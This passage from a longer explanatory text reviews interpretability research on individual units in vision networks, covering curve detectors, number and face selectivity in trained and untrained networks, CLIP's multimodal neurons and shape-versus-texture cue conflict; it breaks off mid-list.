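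Unit 4a:406, in the next layer, shows how drawn curves can mislead. It responds to them like a detector of upward-facing curves, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the team considers it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. This label explains the extra responses, but flat arcs alone would not have suggested it. The team uses the unit to illustrate how subjective such labels can be, because at this depth the network is moving from abstract shapes to objects.

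### When a barely visible change moves the activation

The heat maps also contained thin streaks, where a barely visible change in the orientation or curvature of a drawn arc shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The team calls the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and expects that a search over all pixels, rather than just an arc's orientation and curvature, would find worse cases.

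Such a jump matters less when the unit is already responding very strongly. A fall from 24 to 20 standard deviations still leaves the unit more active than it is for almost any photograph. Lower on the scale, a jump of the same size could take the unit from inactive to an activation that, on the exponential estimate above, fewer than 2% of patches reach. So a very strong response can still be good evidence of a curve, but a moderate response to a single drawing is less reliable.

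The jumps are evidence against the stronger claim that the activation measures how well a curve matches the preferred one. Such a measure should change smoothly, as the tuning curves appear to at a coarse scale. But the jumps don't support any rival label, because we would be no more likely to expect a unit that detected clocks or fur to distinguish two nearly identical arcs. The team also found the same fragility in the second layer's striped-patch detectors, whose label almost everyone accepts, so anyone who rejects the curve label because of this fragility should reject that label too.

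Experimenters should therefore draw many slightly different arcs instead of one. If a unit responds to one drawing of a dog's head but not to another that looks the same, the two results support no conclusion about dog heads.

### Rebuilding the unit by hand

Olah and colleagues also examined how the network computes the unit's response. The units in 3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to a full one. When the two respond most to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the later unit fires when short pieces of curve appear in the right places. Simple detectors of opposing orientations have negative weights along the same arc, which explains why a curve at the wrong angle gives such a low pre-activation.

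This supports the same-mechanism assumption for drawn arcs. A drawn arc contains pieces of curve where the positive weights lie, so it should excite the unit by a known route, and clear curves in photographs should excite it by the same route. The account ignores one ReLU between the two sets of units, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of InceptionV1's curve detectors by writing a short program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial units over five layers, without any training. They then compared the hand-built curve detectors with the learned ones on the same drawn curves. The hand-built units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

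The algorithm that the researchers read from the weights is sufficient to produce roughly the observed tuning. This is stronger evidence than the usual match between two systems' outputs, because the researchers designed the hand-built copy from the learned weights. But the comparison used curves, and both networks should respond to curves if the units are correctly labelled as curve detectors. The hand-built units contain only the connections that the researchers understood, and the learned units might have a secondary function that depends on the others. Photographs without curves would therefore better test whether the learned units respond only to curves. If a learned unit fires on such a photograph and its copy doesn't, a connection that nobody understands may be responsible.

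### Gaps in the family

If the curve units form a family, one unit should take over from the next as a curve rotates. The team first tested this by rotating patches of photographs that excited one curve unit. Its activation fell as that of a neighbour in the family rose. They then plotted the units' responses to drawn curves on a circular graph, which they call a radial tuning curve. In layer 3b, each curve unit responds over one continuous range of angles. The corresponding units in the two preceding layers also give weak responses, which the team calls echoes, to curves 180 degrees away.

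*Beyond topography* (2025), a study of convolutional networks, describes a test that can quantify patterns of this kind. It uses a narrow wedge drawn at 36 positions around a circle, and breaks each unit's tuning curve into components that repeat once, twice or four times per turn. A unit with one preferred direction has mainly the first component, and a unit that responds equally to opposite directions has mainly the second. If the test were applied to curve units, the size of the second component would measure how strong an echo is.

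The radial tuning curves showed that the ten units don't cover every angle. They leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Some units, which the team calls double curve detectors, respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help fill these gaps. This weakens the claim that a family of units, each with one preferred orientation, covers every angle.

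Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations among combinations of units. She trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the part of layer 3b where the curve units are concentrated, and tested its features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding at orientations for which no single unit existed. The network apparently represents these curves in directions that mix several units.

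Gorton also used an SAE to split a double curve detector into three main features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on total feature activation. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion, but the same trend would be expected if representing the curves with two separate features simply incurred a smaller penalty. The trend alone also can't show whether later layers use the two curves separately.

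She calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples rather than a systematic count. The drawn curves strengthen it because she didn't train the SAE on them. The new features had orderly tuning on these curves, though features learned from photographs could have fit photographs well and behaved erratically on bare arcs. How she chose training data may have helped, since she sampled more often from the positions in each photograph where activations were large, and drawn curves also produce large activations.

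Curve features also appear in vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and pass information between them using attention. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports SAE features in the second layer of such a network that respond to drawn curves at specific orientations and together cover all orientations. This repeats the result on family in a network designed very differently from a convolutional one. A tuning curve over orientation gives little evidence about purity, though. Testing purity would require showing these features other shapes, such as the angles Cammarata's team used to test 3b:379.

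The same transformer has a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the grid of patches. It does not respond when the corner falls across several patches. The label *L-shaped corner* is therefore too broad, and an experimenter who always drew the corner in the same place might miss this.

Stimuli for transformers have to allow for the grid of patches into which the model divides an image. *IRIS* (2026) uses gratings, which are patterns of soft light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edge. The set covers 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four phases (sideways shifts of the stripes), giving 720 combinations. Changing the phase helps to separate a unit that responds to the angle of the stripes from one that responds to a light area in a particular place. The design leaves out stripes that are too fine for the patches, because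 these could produce a false pattern and make the tuning curve reflect the grid more than the unit.

### Outlines in AlexNet

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested AlexNet with shapes from an experiment on monkeys. Many cells in V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway, respond to closed shapes whose outline bends in a certain way at a certain place, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The experiment used 51 simple shapes in up to eight rotations, 362 pictures in all. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet the same shapes in white on black.

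The researchers recorded 22,096 values for each picture, counting a unit again after each processing step, such as the ReLU. The network has 10,568 distinct units. Of the 22,096 counted units, 13% gave zero for every shape and 7% gave a nonzero value for only one. The researchers excluded units that responded to far fewer or far more of the shapes than V4 cells do.

They described the rest with a model from the monkey work. It treats an outline as a series of points j, each with a curvature c_j, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position a_j around the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

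R = k · max_j [ exp(−(c_j − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_j − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

where μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how much deviation the unit tolerates, and k is a scale factor. Only the best-matching point of the outline counts. For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer, the best fit has μ_c = 1.0, μ_a = 135° and σ_a of about 23°, which describes a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. If the point moves 45 degrees around the outline, its predicted contribution falls to about 15% of the maximum.

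The model's predictions correlated with this unit's responses at r = 0.78. The best V4 cell had a slightly higher correlation than any unit in AlexNet. The median correlation was somewhat higher for AlexNet's layers from the second onwards than for the 109 V4 cells, but a cell's responses vary between repeated recordings, which lowers its correlation. After a correction for this noise, V4 had the higher median.

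A model with five adjustable constants might fit almost anything, so Pospisil and colleagues ran two controls. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, a value that 99% of the original correlations exceeded. In an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights, 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, though none reached the highest values of the trained network. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that training gave a unit its tuning.

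The journal's reviewers considered the outcome predictable. They argued that a network and a visual system both shaped by natural images should come to represent similar things, and that a convolutional network tolerates shifts in position by design. Pospisil and colleagues replied that laboratory monkeys had never seen most of ImageNet's classes, and that if the network had lacked a property of V4, people would have called that unsurprising too. On position they had direct evidence. They measured how well a unit keeps its preferences when the shapes move, using

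TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the list of responses to all shapes at position i and the sums run over pairs of positions. TI is 1 if the preferences stay the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In the trained network it rose with depth, and only the last four layers approached or exceeded the V4 median. In the untrained network, which has the same design, units in the last layers very rarely reached the trained medians. So sliding the same weights across the picture doesn't by itself give a single unit stable preferences.

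Unit 113 fails this test. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among the shapes had almost no correlation with those at the centre. This may be because the unit responds to lines at a particular angle, which appear in the photographs that excite it most. Pospisil and colleagues think that units in this layer respond to their preferred pattern wherever it lies relative to an object. Another unit in the layer, for example, responds to textures and lines, such as those on a bedspread, as well as it does to the outlines of objects. A shape with a sharp point at the upper left has long edges running towards that point, so the point and the lines were confounded in this set of shapes. Drawn stimuli can confound two properties, as photographs can, but moving the shapes separated them in this case.

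Units in the middle layers fit the outline label better. Among the most V4-like units, one responds to the rounded lower edge of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. The researchers think they would have found more units that prefer dark objects if they had drawn the shapes in black on white, so a unit's failure to respond to the white shapes is weak evidence against an outline label.

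Pospisil and colleagues don't give a single percentage of V4-like units, and any percentage would depend on the thresholds chosen for r and TI. In their reply to the reviewers, they write that "only a minority of units" match V4 once one also considers position, photographs and response strength.

The main problem in the last layers is that drawn shapes activate the units only weakly. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the activation of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times as much in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times as much in the eighth, where each unit stands for one of the 1,000 classes. The weak responses still varied systematically with outline. The unit for red wolves preferred shapes with upward points, and the unit for ping-pong balls preferred shapes with rounded tops. Pospisil and colleagues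 infer that outline is one of several properties that drive these units, along with texture and colour. An experimenter who counted a unit as responding only above half of its best activation on photographs would have recorded no response from these units to any shape, and missed their preference for certain outlines.

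## Can a network trained on objects contain units for number or for faces?

Curves and outlines help a network classify objects in ImageNet, but counting helps little, because the label is "beagle" whether a photograph shows one beagle or four. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) nevertheless reported thousands of units that respond to the number of items in a picture. They identified these units using plain dot patterns, which look nothing like the photographs the network was trained on.

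### Showing dots to an object classifier

Nasr and colleagues trained a convolutional network on ImageNet until it classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They then removed the classification stage and recorded the last convolutional layer. This layer has 768 channels of 7 by 7 positions, and they count each position in each channel as a separate unit, for a total of 37,632 units.

The pictures contained 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items, 16 different numbers in all. Nobody can change the number of dots and nothing else: N dots of area A cover a total area of N × A, so either the total or the size of the dots has to change too. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three sets of pictures:

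- In the standard set, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels, so the total area grew with the number.
- In the first control set, the total area stayed at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between dots at 90 to 100 pixels, so the dots shrank as their number grew.
- In the second control set, the items were circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. When there were more than four, they filled a pentagon of constant perimeter, so the group as a whole didn't spread out.

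The test used 336 pictures, seven for each combination of number and set. For each unit, the team ran a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether average activations differ between groups by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) but neither the set nor the interaction between set and number did. Of all the units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Only about 1% would pass if activations had nothing to do with number, so chance can't explain the result.

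The tuning curves of these units peak at a preferred number and fall gradually on either side. They are wider for larger numbers, but on a logarithmic scale they are more symmetrical and have nearly constant width, like those of neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. More than half of the units prefer one or two items, and only 19 units prefer 22 items.

The peak is partly a product of the method. A unit's preferred number is defined as the one with the highest average activation, so even random activations would show a peak once units are sorted by preferred number. The gradual fall on either side is better evidence, because sorting random activations wouldn't produce it.

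Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of dots, using only the responses of the number-selective units. It was right on 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people and animals, it made more mistakes when the two numbers were close together or large. When it made a mistake, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of what it was on correct trials.

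The activations therefore carry information about number, which the second network learned to use by training on 4,800 dot pictures. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of sensitivity, and it leaves open whether the original classifier uses the information.

### What else changes with the number of dots

The controls rule out some confounded properties but not all. The total length of the dots' edges, calculated from the published sizes, still increases with the number of dots. In the standard set it grows from about 44 pixels for one dot to 1,320 for thirty. In the first control set it grows from about 120 to 670, because many small dots have more edge than one large dot of the same total area. The response of a unit sensitive to edge length would therefore vary with number in both sets. It would also differ somewhat between the two sets, which the analysis of variance should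 detect if there are enough pictures.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that seven pictures per combination were far too few. When they repeated the analysis with 20 pictures per combination, about 2% of units passed, and with 80, none did. They concluded that the network has no number sense.

That conclusion is too strong. The criterion requires a unit to show no *significant* effect of the set, and such an effect is easier to miss with few pictures. In a direct comparison of two sets, the difference between their averages must exceed roughly a third of the scatter to be significant with seven pictures per combination, but only about a tenth with 80. Zhang and Wu's result shows that every unit that responds to number also responds a little to something else about the dots, but a unit could fail their test even if number explained nearly all the variation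 in its activation.

Measuring how much each property contributes would be more informative. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave people and networks the same comparison task with dot pictures. They designed the pictures to vary number and the properties that usually accompany it, such as density and area, so that they could estimate the influence of each.

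Another of Zhang and Wu's experiments supports them better. They trained a network of the same design to classify dot pictures by number, and 68.4% of its units passed. About 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination, so units can meet the strict standard when the network is trained on number. But even these units depended on the training pictures. When Zhang and Wu made the dots' sizes vary by 50% more than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, and no unit passed with 100 pictures per combination. The tuning curves for larger numbers also lost their shape. For one, two and four dots, the curves kept their peaks and the network remained highly accurate. The evidence for the label *number* is therefore much stronger for small numbers than for large ones, even in a network trained to classify by number.

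### Networks that nobody trained

The more serious challenge came from a control in which Zhang and Wu gave the same network random weights and showed it the same kind of pictures. In the random network, 12.8% of the units passed the test, more than in the trained one, and their tuning curves also resembled those of monkey neurons.

A group at KAIST, a Korean university, made a similar discovery but drew the opposite conclusion. In an early version of the work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling destroys the learned pattern of weights but keeps their values, so some trace of training remains. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021, using networks with random initial weights. According to KAIST Breakthroughs'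 *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the number-selective units they found let the network compare two numbers even when the total area or size of the dots was misleading.

Kim and co-workers traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activation only rises or only falls as the number of dots grows. A small invented example shows how such units can combine. Suppose that for n dots one earlier unit returns n/4 and another returns 4/n, and that a later unit happens to have a weight of −1 for each and a constant of 3:

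y = max(0, 3 − n/4 − 4/n)

The later unit's output is then 0 for one dot, 0.5 for two, 1 for four, 0.5 for eight and 0 for sixteen. Its tuning curve peaks at four dots and is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, although no step involves counting. The earlier units need only respond to something that grows or shrinks with the number of dots, such as the amount of edge or empty background.

Nasr and colleagues had reported that their trained network didn't need rising and falling units, since silencing them left the tuning curves essentially unchanged. The two results may not conflict, because Nasr and colleagues silenced only the rising and falling units that had also passed the test for number selectivity. A unit whose response rises with number but also depends on dot size would not have been silenced.

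What the untrained networks imply for the original claim can be put in steps:

1. In a network trained on objects, some units respond to the number of dots, with no detectable effect of which set the picture came from.
2. In a network with random weights, a similar share of units pass the same test, and their tuning curves look much the same.
3. Training can't explain the random network's units, because it had none.
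4. A unit in the trained network therefore had a fair chance of passing even if training did nothing to make it respond to number.
5. So passing the test is weak evidence that training gave the unit number as its content.

If training contributed nothing, we would expect about 12.8% of units to pass, based on Zhang and Wu's random network, and 9.6% of the trained network's units did. The untrained AlexNet in Pospisil and colleagues' study of outlines was a more useful comparison, because none of its units reached the highest correlations found after training.

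The argument leaves a good deal standing. A trained unit's activation may still carry information about number, and later layers may still use it. Training could also have preserved a useful response that the initial weights produced by accident. Zhang and Wu treat number-selective units in a random network as an absurdity that discredits the test. The KAIST group instead sees them as a possible explanation of how newborn animals can have a sense of number before they have seen much. Both positions accept that the tuning needs no training, and they differ over whether such units deserve the label. (Whether a unit without a training history can have content at all is a separate, philosophical question.)

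In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) studied an object-recognition network that had not been trained on number. They found units that respond most to a picture with no dots and progressively less as dots are added. They then removed these units to test whether the network's judgements depended on them, which tuning curves alone can't show. The removal impaired judgements of zero in particular. Still, an empty picture also has no edges, and a unit that responds less as the number of edges increases would have the same tuning curve.

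Dot patterns may be too easy to show what training adds. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one on pictures of real scenes, and found that the way groups of units jointly encode number in these pictures depends on training. The proposed reason is that a network has to separate objects from their background before it can respond to their number. Dots on a plain background are already separate, which may be why an untrained network can work well on them.

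The list of properties that random networks respond to has grown. *Multiple Numerical Representations Within Single Units of Deep Neural Networks* (Cho, 2026) cites work that found some units in untrained networks that are selective for the ratio of two numbers and others that are selective for their difference. As more such properties are found, a response to any one of them becomes weaker evidence about a particular trained unit.

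### Faces in random weights

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found the same with faces. The team, also from KAIST, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 greyscale pictures each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any other class (p < 0.001). Over 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (about 0.6%) met this criterion. Chance alone would produce about 20 at most.

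These units then did well on several tests of face selectivity. They responded more to intact faces than to scrambled faces or to images that keep a face's texture but not its layout. Their preference for faces held in four new sets of pictures, one of them computer-generated, and over a fairly wide range of sizes, positions and rotations. They responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones, as face cells in monkeys do. If somebody reported these results for a unit in a trained classifier, most readers would accept that the classifier had learned to detect faces.

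Baek and colleagues also found units selective for things other than faces. In one comparison, they counted 772 units selective for horns, 465 for faces, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. With ImageNet photographs, they found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 classes, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. Classes tended to have more selective units when the pictures within the class produced similar activations (r = 0.59).

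A likely explanation is that faces share a simple layout of light and dark areas, and a few of the tens of thousands of random combinations of edges and patches happen to match it. If so, a better label than *face* would be something like *pale rounded shape with dark patches in roughly these places*. Scrambling a face also destroys this layout, so the scrambled pictures can't show which label is right.

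Baek and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, a support vector machine, to tell faces from other pictures using the units' activations. It did nearly as well with the 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units. But it also did about as well with only the units selective for other classes, since a picture that activates none of the hand, horn, flower or chair units is probably a face. A classifier can therefore identify faces from a group of units even if none of them is a plausible face detector.

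Training did change the units compared with those in the network with random weights. After training on ImageNet with a class of faces added, the network had fewer face-selective units, but they were more selective and detected faces better. The units became less selective after training on classes without recognisable faces, and also after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains many faces but no class for them. If a unit becomes more selective for faces only when training rewards distinguishing faces from other things, that change is better evidence of content acquired in training than the selectivity alone.

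### What an unexpected object shares with the usual ones

To distinguish *face* from *dark patches in roughly these places*, an experimenter needs something that has the layout but isn't a face, such as the illusory face people see in an electrical socket.

*Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which face cells in monkeys responded to objects that look like faces to people. The cells still responded when the pictures were scrambled so that they no longer looked like faces, which suggests that the cells were detecting local features rather than the whole arrangement. Oddly, the units in Baek and colleagues' untrained network look more like detectors of whole faces than these cells do, though the two experiments scrambled different things.

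Lappe and colleagues studied a related case, neurons in regions of the monkey's brain that prefer bodies but that some objects also excite. They wanted to know what these objects have in common with bodies. Their method uses an image classifier, ResNet-50, as a stand-in for the brain:

1. Show the monkey pictures of a computer-generated macaque in many poses. Fit weights w so that a weighted sum of the classifier's activations, Σ wᵢaᵢ, predicts the neural response.
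2. Take an object that excites the neurons strongly, with activations bᵢ. Among the body pictures, find the one with the highest similarity, s = Σ βᵢ, where

   βᵢ = (wᵢaᵢ)(wᵢbᵢ) / (‖w∘a‖ ‖w∘b‖)

Here w∘a is the vector of products wᵢaᵢ, and the double bars denote its length. The third step is to work backwards through the classifier from each activation to find which pixels would change it most. These pixel maps are scaled to the same total strength and added with the weights βᵢ, once for the object and once for the body.

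The result is a pair of pictures with the shared features highlighted. An activation contributes only if it is present in both pictures and affects the neuron.

For the fur hat that excites the dog unit, suppose three activations, for fur, snout and eyes, each have a weight of 1. A dog photograph gives 3, 2 and 2, and the hat gives 4, 0 and 0. Then β is 0.73 for fur and 0 for the other two, so the method highlights only the fur. The total highlighting can't exceed s, so two pictures with little in common produce a faint map.

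Although Lappe and colleagues fitted the weights only to bodies, the predictions for objects correlated significantly with the real responses at about 94% of recording sites in one region and 95% in the other. The same visual features must therefore explain part of the response to both bodies and objects. Most of the highlighted areas were parts, such as long thin pieces of objects that matched arms and shoulders, and others that matched tails, heads or torsos. For such neurons, *extended structure* may be a better label than *body*. But some objects that strongly excited the neurons shared no visible feature with any of the preferred bodies. The published examples also come from sites where the model predicted well.

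Lappe and colleagues also tried the method on six artificial neurons, each a weighted sum of ResNet-50's activations that they constructed to prefer one category. The highlighted areas again showed features common in the preferred category. A unit inside a classifier would be easier to study than a biological neuron in one respect, because its weights are known rather than estimated.

The method has a weakness that would also apply to classifiers. Each βᵢ contains the square of the weight wᵢ, so a negative weight counts as much as a positive one. If straw lowers a unit's activation and both pictures contain straw, the method highlights the straw as a shared feature even though the unit responds in spite of it. Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the highlighted fragments on their own. This would expose the mistake, because a fragment that drives the response should still produce one.

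## Do units that respond to photographs also respond to drawings, words and conflicting cues?

In 2005 neuroscientists reported that some cells in the human brain respond to one particular person. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Researchers at OpenAI later found something similar in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a Spider-Man unit, which they found by looking at the pictures that most activated CLIP's units. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, and also to comic-book drawings, spider icons and an image of the word "spider".

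A drawing lacks the texture of the real costume, and a written word lacks both its texture and its shape. A unit that responds to photographs, drawings and words therefore seems to represent Spider-Man, or something closely related, and not just the look of a red and blue suit.

### The Spider-Man unit and the Halle Berry cell

Goh and colleagues used example photographs, drawings and written words to compare the Halle Berry brain cell with CLIP's Spider-Man unit (unit 244 in the penultimate layer) and unit 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to people's faces. The brain cell and the Spider-Man unit respond to all three kinds of example, but unit 483 has no significant response to drawings of faces or to text.

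The comparison between the Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man unit is more an illustration than an experiment, because the two didn't receive the same pictures and the pictures printed for the cell are substitutes for the originals. According to OpenAI, the cell responded to the text "Halle Berry" but not to other names, whereas the Spider-Man unit responds to "spider" and several other words. Goh and colleagues compare such units to topics. The Spider-Man unit also responds to the heroes and villains of the films, much as an Obama unit responds weakly to Michelle Obama.

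A unit might also respond to a word's letters rather than its meaning. CLIP has a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. It also has units for fragments such as "-ing", whose responses seem to depend on how many letters of a string would need to change to match the fragment. Spelling is a less likely explanation for the Spider-Man unit, because it responds to text about other characters from the films, and most of their names don't resemble "spider".

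### Sorting pictures by activation

Goh and colleagues studied a few units in more detail, including one for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. As Cammarata had done for a curve unit, they took pictures from every band of the unit's activation (about 650 in all) and sorted them by hand.

More than 90% of the pictures that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. "Related" includes effigies, caricatures and campaign hats, which also activate the unit, so the result supports the label *things associated with Trump* better than *Trump*. As with the curve unit, we learn little from this method about how often the unit fails to respond to him.

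For this reason the team also selected photographs by person instead of by activation. They searched the web for photographs of eleven well-known people giving a speech at a microphone, removed those without a clear view of the face, and compared the median activation for each person. Trump's was the highest, and politicians close to him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker responses. The setting can't explain the difference, because everyone was at a microphone.

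Another unit, which responds to East Africa, shows why sampling every band is useful. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations are far more common and seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top images would misjudge what the unit usually responds to.

The sorted pictures came from the same distribution as CLIP's training data. They show how varied a unit's responses are within that distribution, but they don't test the unit outside it.

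### When a written label contradicts the picture

Text in a picture can also conflict with the object shown. Goh and colleagues printed text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the model's top class changed to a target class. The model classified a photograph of a chihuahua with "pizza" written across it as a pizza, with a probability of 84%. The most effective labels succeeded on 97% of the photographs while altering only about 7% of the pixels. Others succeeded less often. With "shark", the model classified 62% of the photographs as great white sharks, and with "$$$" it classified 36% as piggy banks. Handwritten notes stuck to real objects often changed the model's classification too.

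The team found some of these labels by trying the names of ImageNet classes, and others by looking at what text excited particular units. The second group is better evidence about units. For example, a unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, which suggested that dollar signs would make the model classify images as piggy banks. If such a prediction is correct, that is evidence that the unit's response to text affects the classification.

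CLIP has no built-in list of ImageNet classes, so Goh and colleagues measured these success rates using an extra layer trained to convert the activations of CLIP's units into class scores. The layer gives weight to the piggy-bank unit because, in ordinary photographs, a high activation of that unit is good evidence of a piggy bank. Dollar signs also activate the unit, which misleads the layer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what activates the unit than of how CLIP itself uses it. Printed words also change the activations of many other units. Silencing the piggy-bank unit and checking whether "$$$" still misled the layer would isolate that unit's contribution.

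Two further experiments used CLIP's matching of pictures with text. The first was the Stroop test from psychology, in which the name of a colour appears in ink of a different colour. People are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the ink, and CLIP also had a very high error rate. In the second, the team gave CLIP a blank picture and raised the activation of a single unit that they had linked to an emotion word. The picture then matched that word more strongly. This is direct evidence that the unit affects how CLIP matches pictures with text, because the team changed only that unit's activation.

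### How much of this had CLIP already seen?

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet (Fortune, 2021). A collection of that size must include plenty of comic-book panels and film posters, many with captions that name the characters. A drawing of Spider-Man is out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but probably not for CLIP.

This limits what the response to drawings can establish. *Red and blue fabric* is still a poor label, because the unit fires for drawings without the texture of fabric. A more plausible alternative to *Spider-Man* is that training gave the unit a list of separate triggers, such as photographs of the costume, drawings of it and the word "spider". If all three were common in the training set, the list predicts the same responses as the label *Spider-Man*. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a style absent from the training set,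 since the list would not include it.

Studies of whole models suggest that familiarity with a style matters a great deal. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed from CLIP's training set every picture more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's pictures are. The retrained models did almost as well as before, which at first seemed to be evidence against the importance of familiarity. But the filtering had removed near copies of the test pictures and left more than ten million renditions (drawings, paintings and the like), at least 6.4% of the reduced training set.

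When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed all renditions from the training data in 2024, accuracy on clean rendition tests fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same whether they trained on 4 million pictures or 57 million. When they replaced 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed, falling from 39.7% to 39.0%. These experiments used LAION, so they are only a guide to the CLIP models that OpenAI trained on its own data.

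Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what remains, in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on captioned pictures that were nearly all photographs, and added other styles one group at a time, keeping the training sets at comparable sizes. Every model then had to classify the same set of sketches. The classes on the test were familiar from photographs, but only the last model had seen sketches of them:

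| Added to the photographs | Sketches classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Those styles, and sketches of other classes on the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| Those styles, and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9% |
| Those styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

A model that had never been trained on sketches could therefore recognise some of them, and other styles of artwork helped. Surprisingly, adding some sketches made the result slightly worse (third row). Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen sketched. The fourth row fits this explanation. When the training sketches showed only things that weren't possible answers, the shortcut no longer led to a wrong answer, and accuracy rose.

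Crude doodles from a drawing game were much harder to classify. One model classified 46.2% of them correctly after training on doodles of the same classes, but 0.7% when it had seen those classes only in other styles. Yet the model's final outputs for doodles were close to its outputs for other pictures. Kempf and colleagues therefore identified, for each class and style, the units that contributed most to the prediction and the earlier units that most influenced them. Doodles shared fewer of these important units with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. On a measure that also takes the connections between units into account, the similarity was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles.

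That difference is modest, and the experiment doesn't prove that separate computation caused the failure. But it is a reason to be careful about assuming a shared mechanism, because a unit late in the network can respond to both a photograph and a doodle of the same thing even though much of the activity behind the two responses is different.

None of these results is about the Spider-Man unit itself. A direct test would be to look for such a unit in a CLIP model trained without drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' rendition-free training set would suit this test well because their filter was also designed to exclude images that are mainly text. If a unit in that model responded to both photographs of the costume and comic-book panels, a list of triggers learned in training could hardly explain its response to the panels.

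### Shape against texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and co-workers made cue-conflict pictures, in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People mostly identified the objects by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture, and the test became standard.

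Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They have three complaints about the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" often includes colours and recognisable pieces of the second object. In a boat repainted with chairs, for instance, parts of the chairs' outlines survive.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is much more of it than there is of the shape. A network that adds up evidence from the whole picture will favour it.
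- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

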